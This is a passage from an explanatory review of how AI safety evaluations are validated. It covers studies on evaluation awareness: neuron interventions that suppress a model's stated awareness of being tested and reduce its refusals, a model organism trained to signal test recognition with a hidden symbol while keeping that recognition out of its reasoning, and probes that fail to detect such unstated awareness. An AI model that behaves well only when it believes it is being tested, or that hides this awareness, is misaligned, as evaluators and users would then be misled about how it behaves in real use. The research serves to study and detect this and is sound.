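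The researchers first found the neurons most closely tied to stated awareness. For each of the model's 1.77 million neurons, they compared activity during sentences that mentioned a test with activity during the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed the activity of the neurons with the largest differences at its average in the other sentences. Stated awareness had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across the combinations of model and benchmark in the main experiments, which also covered three Olmo versions. With 5,000 neurons fixed, it fell to at most 1.4% in every combination. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Scores in science, mathematics and instruction-following showed no large decline, so the model was still working properly.

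The change also lowered the score of a probe that Feng and colleagues had built from separate data. The scores with and without the change came from the same recorded passages, so different wording couldn't account for the result. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered the score by 4.1 units, compared with 0.5 for the same number of random neurons. On prompts alone, before the model had written any reasoning, the score fell by 2.0 units, but holding random neurons lowered it by 1.1, so more than half of the fall could have come from disturbing any 30,000 neurons.

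Refusals fell too, and Feng and colleagues distinguished three routes by which this could have happened:

- The reasoning no longer mentions a test, and the model bases its answer partly on its reasoning.
- The model's unstated awareness becomes weaker.
- The neurons feed directly into the model's refusal signal, so holding them weakens that signal.

To isolate the direct route, they first calculated a refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. It is the average difference in activations between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. If holding the neurons changes a layer's output by Δ, they applied this instead:

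Δ − (r · Δ)r

The subtraction removes only the part of the change that lies along r. The layer's contribution to the refusal signal therefore stays the same, while stated awareness remains suppressed.

On SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests, QwQ-32B refused 59.7% of the time. Holding 10,000 neurons reduced this to 54.0%, and preserving the refusal component raised it to 57.3%. The direct route accounts for a little over half of the 5.7-point fall. Feng and colleagues split the rest by whether the untreated model had mentioned a test in its reasoning. The table shows the results for three sizes of intervention, with 95% intervals in brackets.

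| Neurons held | Fall in refusals | Missing awareness text | Unstated awareness and other internal changes | Direct route to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

A model's written statements of awareness therefore explain only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, and all three intervals include zero. In a separate comparison, limited to requests where neither the untreated nor the treated model mentioned a test, holding 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

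The share is small partly because the model mentioned tests in only 108 of the 1,320 untreated outputs (about 8%). With 10,000 neurons held and the refusal component preserved, refusals fell by about 3 points among those 108 outputs and about 2 points among the rest (author's own calculation). Missing text might explain more of the fall on a benchmark where half of the outputs mention a test.

### What the mediation analysis assumes

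The decomposition does not measure unstated awareness. The middle share is whatever remains after the other two, so 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the share due to unstated awareness and also includes any unrelated internal change. Feng and colleagues state that a lower probe score means less awareness only if the probe captures unstated awareness and the model represents awareness linearly, as a direction in its activations. If the probe detects the style of test questions, the neurons may have lowered its score without making the model any less aware.

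The "direct" route to refusal may also depend on awareness. If recognising a test strengthens a model's refusal signal, the neurons that carry this recognition would feed into the refusal direction, and preserving that component would restore refusals, as Feng and colleagues observed. They would count this as the direct route even though awareness was the cause. Their result shows that the same neurons contribute to both stated awareness and refusal, but not that half of the effect is unrelated to awareness. One could test this further by activating these neurons during harmful requests in ordinary conversations with no sign of a test, and checking whether refusals rise before any sign of awareness does.

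Comparing the neuron method with steering provides another check, because both intervene on the same model. The figures are for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require software tools.

| QwQ-32B on AgentHarm | Stated awareness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| Steered away from awareness | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| 10,000 neurons held | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Under steering, refusals fell by 2.6 points for each point of stated awareness lost, compared with 0.7 points when the neurons were held (author's own calculation). A single underlying awareness with fixed loadings would have produced the same ratio both times. The floor at zero can't explain the difference, because it would have limited the loss of stated awareness when the neurons were held and so raised the lower ratio. The steering ratio is imprecise, since the 3-point loss of stated awareness could be due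 to chance (p = 0.073). Even so, a developer who counted refusals after steering to remove awareness would probably be measuring some effects that have little to do with awareness.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

Several studies from 2026 seem to contradict one another on this question. Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the research company Goodfire and AISI, found that models mentioned being tested in about 3% to 6% of outputs. Bharadwaj and Kirk report that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those outputs than in the rest. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (author's calculation).

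Awareness may not cause the difference, because blatantly harmful requests are likely to provoke both suspicion and refusal. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared outputs with and without stated awareness on the same question. The gap in refusals varied widely during training. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, though with a lot of noise, and showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences between questions, but a model that happens to reason more cautiously on one attempt may still be more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

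An experiment can avoid this problem by editing the reasoning directly. Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff added statements of test awareness to models' reasoning or removed them. Donnelly and colleagues report that these edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. This is consistent with the small share that Feng and colleagues attribute to awareness text. It doesn't show that awareness itself is harmless, because a model may still recognize a test after the sentence saying so is deleted.

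Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues instead trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. As Donnelly and colleagues describe the result, this knowledge may make models score as safer even when they never mention being tested. This would be worrying if the models behave well only when they recognise a test. But the documents may have taught them what a safe answer looks like, in which case they would be safer with real users as well. Testing the models on requests that don't resemble any evaluation would help distinguish these cases.

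These results are compatible if stated awareness mainly reflects processes that affect refusal and only weakly causes refusal itself. Some evidence on other behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described experiments in which removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Awareness of being watched may be more relevant when a model is deciding whether to deceive someone than when it is deciding whether to refuse an obviously harmful request.

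Averages may also hide opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its output framed the test as one of ability than when it framed the test as one of safety. A judge that labels both kinds of remark as "evaluation awareness" therefore combines remarks that predict very different behaviour. If an intervention removes both kinds, the overall refusal rate may hardly change even though each kind affects it.

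### Planting awareness in a model

All of these studies lack a reliable record of which prompts the model recognised as tests. Researchers can create one by training a model to give a visible signal whenever it recognises a test. A model that has been given a trait so that researchers can study that trait is called a model organism.

One such model adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it believes someone is testing it. *Measuring Non-Verbalised Eval Awareness* compares the extra type hints with what the model writes in its reasoning. By default, when the model added extra hints, it nearly always also stated that it was being tested. When researchers told it to answer without reasoning, it could add the hints without saying so. Stated awareness may therefore be a fairly good proxy for actual awareness when a model reasons at length, but a poor one when it answers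 immediately.

Donnelly and colleagues built a more general version from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on 164,470 artificial documents about a fictional family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the symbol in its answers but leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. Researchers can use the symbol to label each output without relying on the model to describe its awareness in words.

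They varied the system prompt to check that the model's use of the symbol depends on the idea of evaluation. When told only that it was an X100 model, the model added the symbol to 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When also told that this was an evaluation, it added the symbol to 94.3%. When told that this was not an evaluation, it added the symbol to less than 1% of answers on every benchmark.

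Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes and two other ways of interpreting activations. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce, and an Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The team built all of these on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant.

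No method worked reliably. Just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the best version of the lens and 0.63 for the best version of the oracle. A probe's score of 0.93 on a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH was misleading, because the puzzles began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

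That probe used the same 16-pair recipe as Heidari and colleagues' probe, and its median was only 0.49. Yet steering along its direction changed how often the symbol appeared. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 5.0% to 40.8% when Donnelly and colleagues steered towards evaluation and fell to 0.2% when they steered the other way. Heidari and colleagues had also found weak prediction but effective steering, with stated awareness as the outcome. The symbol's rate was far from its floor on several benchmarks, so rare statements and a strict judge can't fully explain the pattern. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a probe can identify which prompts a model has recognised as tests.

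However, the symbol is itself a proxy, and it captures some kinds of awareness better than others. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had written that the question looked like a test item (correlation 0.42). It was almost uncorrelated with the original model's suspicions about why someone was asking (−0.09), which mostly arose on safety benchmarks. On AgentHarm, the symbol appeared in only 6.3% of answers even when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The known answer this model provides is therefore better for exam-like questions than for the harmful requests and tool-based tasks that safety tests often use.

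The probes' poor results have more than one possible explanation. The extra training may have moved the awareness signal to a new direction, where probes built on the original model would miss it. A developer could check by training a new probe on the symbol itself, using some benchmarks, and testing it on others. If the new probe succeeded, the information was present, but in a direction the old probes didn't measure. If it failed even on exam-like questions, probes of this kind would be poorly suited to detecting awareness that a model does not state.

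## Correlations across models and trials with users

Donnelly and colleagues planted a symbol in a model so they could check probes against something other than another probe. Developers can't plant a comparable sign of hazardous biological skill, but they can look outside the treated model for evidence about which proxy to trust. They can compare scores across many models to see which tests correlate, and run trials with users to see what people achieve with a model's help.

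### Separating capability from size

Ryan Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyses 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of test results. Each model had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects.

Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and subtracted the prediction. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement but not most of it. Parameter count is a rough measure of scale because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and some of the remaining 0.48 may reflect that.

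An ordinary factor model of these scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, places capabilities between size and scores:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

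The weight w measures how strongly size raises a capability, and the remainder captures differences between models of the same size. The second line is the usual factor model, except that Kearns transformed the scores to account for guessing and for accuracy levelling off near 100%.

With this model, Kearns found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He links them to simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps. He got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) when he transformed the scores but left size out, so including size did not break up the dominant factor. That factor therefore seems to have come largely from treating raw accuracy as a linear measure of capability. Size still predicted between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors.

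To test how well scores could be predicted, Kearns hid one set of puzzles and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the hidden set, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.561 for size alone.

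Scores on other tests are thus much better predictors than size. The structured model's lead over the rival could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and a single set of puzzles accounts for about 70% of it (author's own calculation). The sample may also contain many near-duplicates. When Ilić and Gignac used the same leaderboard earlier, they removed redundant models and went from 3,862 to 591.

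The thesis is of little direct help in choosing between multiple-choice and open-answer biology tests, because all 19 puzzle sets share one format and none concerns safety. Kearns also says that his model does not support causal claims, and suggests that later researchers intervene inside models.

### Why correlated tests can respond differently

Differences in model size alone can make two tests correlate strongly. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with model size and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the average in Kearns's data. Filtering virology out of the training text without changing the model's size could still lower one score and leave the other unchanged.

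A high correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that one test can stand in for another after an intervention. A correlation with tests of a different trait is more informative. Desai and colleagues found such a correlation for BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (difference 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). If an intervention damaged a model's reasoning, its BBQ accuracy might fall, and the developer might wrongly report that the model had become more prejudiced.

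Desai and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. A developer can use the two scores together to check the effect of an intervention. If the refusal score improves and the over-refusal score worsens, the model has probably become more reluctant to answer in general, and the developer shouldn't conclude that it has become better at recognising danger.

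### Equal scores before training, different scores after it

Scores also leave out how a model will respond to further training. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, prove a simple theorem about this. Take two models with identical scores on every test, and give both the same extra training. Call the resulting changes in their scores r and r′. Any rule that looks only at current scores must make the same prediction for both models, so

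larger of the two errors ≥ ½ × distance between r and r′

For example, if training raises one model's score by 10 points and the other's by 2, the best single prediction for both is a rise of 6 points, which is wrong by 4 points for each model.

The theorem does not establish that such pairs of models exist. Liu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 135 versions of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawn from five families. They gave every version four short practice sessions on artificial tasks, such as rewriting symbols, and recorded how its abilities changed. They then tested whether these changes predicted each version's response to training on mathematics, code, science or reading. For two of the families, they fixed their predictions before running that training.

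| Family held back | Error using current scores | Error using responses to practice |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.339 | 0.712 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.172 | 0.544 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of the responses in the other families. In both cases, responses to practice roughly halved the error, so they contained information that current scores lacked. These responses were less reliable for predicting whether an ability would improve or decline. On GLM, the method chosen for that purpose had a balanced accuracy of 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On Granite, its accuracy was 0.657, almost the same as the 0.654 from current scores.

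Each practice session used only 32 examples, and all the abilities were ordinary. The experiment therefore doesn't show how two models with the same WMDP score would respond to unlearning, but it gives a developer good reason to measure each model's response. Recovery tests rely on the same principle.

### How often benchmark designers check validity

The designers of a benchmark may not have established what it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

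| What the articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions that articles did give, 47.8% were contested. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). "Evidence of construct validity" is also a broad category, and could include an argument that the tasks resembled real work. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring incidental skills separately. For example, if a test requires a strict answer format, its designers should test models on the format alone. Few developers will find this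 already done for the biology test they want to use.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other could use the internet but not language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no technical instruction. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

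The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

Only nine of 153 people succeeded on the main outcome, so it was close to a floor and was unlikely to show a modest benefit. Other measures from the same trial looked more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, these 21 results are not independent.

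After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling of the chance of success. It is reasonable evidence against a much larger effect for these models and users.

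### Comparing the trial with the benchmarks

Benchmark results for the same generation of models had suggested a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. OpenAI reported that o3, one of the models in the trial, matched or beat experts on several such tests. Before the trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both the success rate and how much the models would help.

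Results from a written task were also much stronger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an AISI study in which non-experts tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet.

| Measure of how much a model helps | Estimate |
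|---|---|
| Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds |
| Growing cells | 1.25 times the success rate |
| A typical laboratory task (combined estimate) | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Completing the core sequence | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

Odds exaggerate the contrast a little. If 10% of people succeed without a model, 4.7 times the odds means 34% succeed with one, or 3.4 times as many. But units and low statistical power don't fully explain the gap between writing and doing. Raising the laboratory trial's 6.6% to 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 25% finished the core sequence, whereas the upper end of the trial's interval corresponds to about 17% (author's own calculations). The studies used different people and possibly different models, but the simplest explanation is that planning laboratory work and carrying it out are distinct capabilities.

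In the trial, models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

Hong and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks measure what an expert could get from a model. Benchmark questions use technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

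A second trial could help separate these explanations. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had novices attempt the benchmark tasks on a computer to measure how much a model improved their performance. If novices with a model score well on a benchmark but similar people fail in the laboratory, the obstacle is probably practical skill. If novices also do badly on the benchmark, they are probably failing to get good answers from the model. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, so individual differences could strongly affect those results.

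### What the laboratory trial cannot settle

Hong and colleagues varied whether people had access to a model but didn't test the effect of adding a safeguard. Their result is relevant to what a benchmark score predicts, but it can't show whether filtering or unlearning makes a model less useful to an attacker.

Answering that question would require a trial that gives one group a filtered model and another an unfiltered one. It would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% (author's own calculation). This assumes that the unfiltered model doubles the completion rate and that filtering removes the whole benefit; a smaller difference would require more people. Measuring how far people get, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, would probably require fewer. But the steps are proxies, as suppressed heartbeats were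 in the arrhythmia trial, and a safeguard could slow people down early without reducing the number who finish.

Hong and colleagues warn against using this result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving.

### How Anthropic weighed conflicting tests

Developers have to make decisions about new models before anyone can run an eight-week trial, and they usually explain those decisions in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. *Section 2*, which summarizes the risk evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists several biological tests that give different impressions of the model.

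| Test of Claude Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology trial with human participants | 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions about laboratory problems) | 0.574, at the top of a range that began at 0.40 for the models compared |
| Long virology tasks | All models between 0.79 and 1.00 |
| Predicting what biological sequences do | Above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists, but not consistently at the 90th |

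The human trial suggests a substantial improvement over Opus 4.6, while the Virology Capabilities Test suggests a smaller advance over earlier models. The long tasks could barely show an improvement because of a measurement failure, as some models had already reached the maximum score. The sequence test probably measures a distinct capability, since predicting what a new sequence will do is different from helping someone through a known procedure.

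Anthropic's policy allows for such differences by setting two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its 2026 card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

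Using two thresholds avoids averaging different abilities into one score, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough for either threshold. A mistake in one decision can also affect later ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same level of protection as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic underestimated the risk from Mythos 5, it may have underestimated the risk from Opus 5 too.

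MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, criticises the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusion that a later model also did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR objects to the company's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. It adds that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

This is a fair criticism of how quickly Anthropic can update its evidence, because developers can't easily repeat a human trial for every new version. It is a weaker reason to prefer automated tests, because the gap between benchmarks and the novice trial shows how far an automated score can be from what people achieve. A developer could run automated tests on each version and repeat the human trial when the scores change. That would work only if the scores could still rise and had tracked the results of earlier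 human trials.

### Acting when the evidence is divided

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections, known as ASL-3, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the company's tests supported this decision. The answer depends on what the tests had to show, because it takes much less evidence to show that they can no longer rule out danger than to show that danger exists.

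Unequal costs can justify acting on the weaker claim. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if the developer releases it without protection and it is, and C the cost of protection. If the protection works, it is worth having when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be ten times the cost, the developer should add the protection whenever p is above 10%. The invented example below shows how this applies to two conflicting tests. Before testing, the developer puts the chance of danger at 5%. Test A gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Test B gives a reassuring result for 40% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. The developer gets an alarm from A and reassurance from B. If the tests' errors are independent, the probability of danger is

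(0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 17%

The model is probably safe, but 17% is above the 10% threshold, so the developer should protect it.

The conclusion depends on test A being valid. Suppose A gives an alarming result for 80% of models, whether they are safe or dangerous. The alarm then carries no information, and the probability of danger falls to about 3%. Acting on the most worrying proxy therefore makes sense only after the developer has checked that it responds to the capability.

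The rule also becomes too strict as the number of tests grows. With ten independent tests that each give a false alarm for 10% of safe models, a safe model has a 65% chance of triggering at least one (author's own calculation). False alarms can do harm because protections can also block scientists who work on vaccines. A developer can limit this problem by choosing a few validated tests in advance and stating which results would lead to action. Otherwise, it can pick whichever test supports the decision it already prefers.
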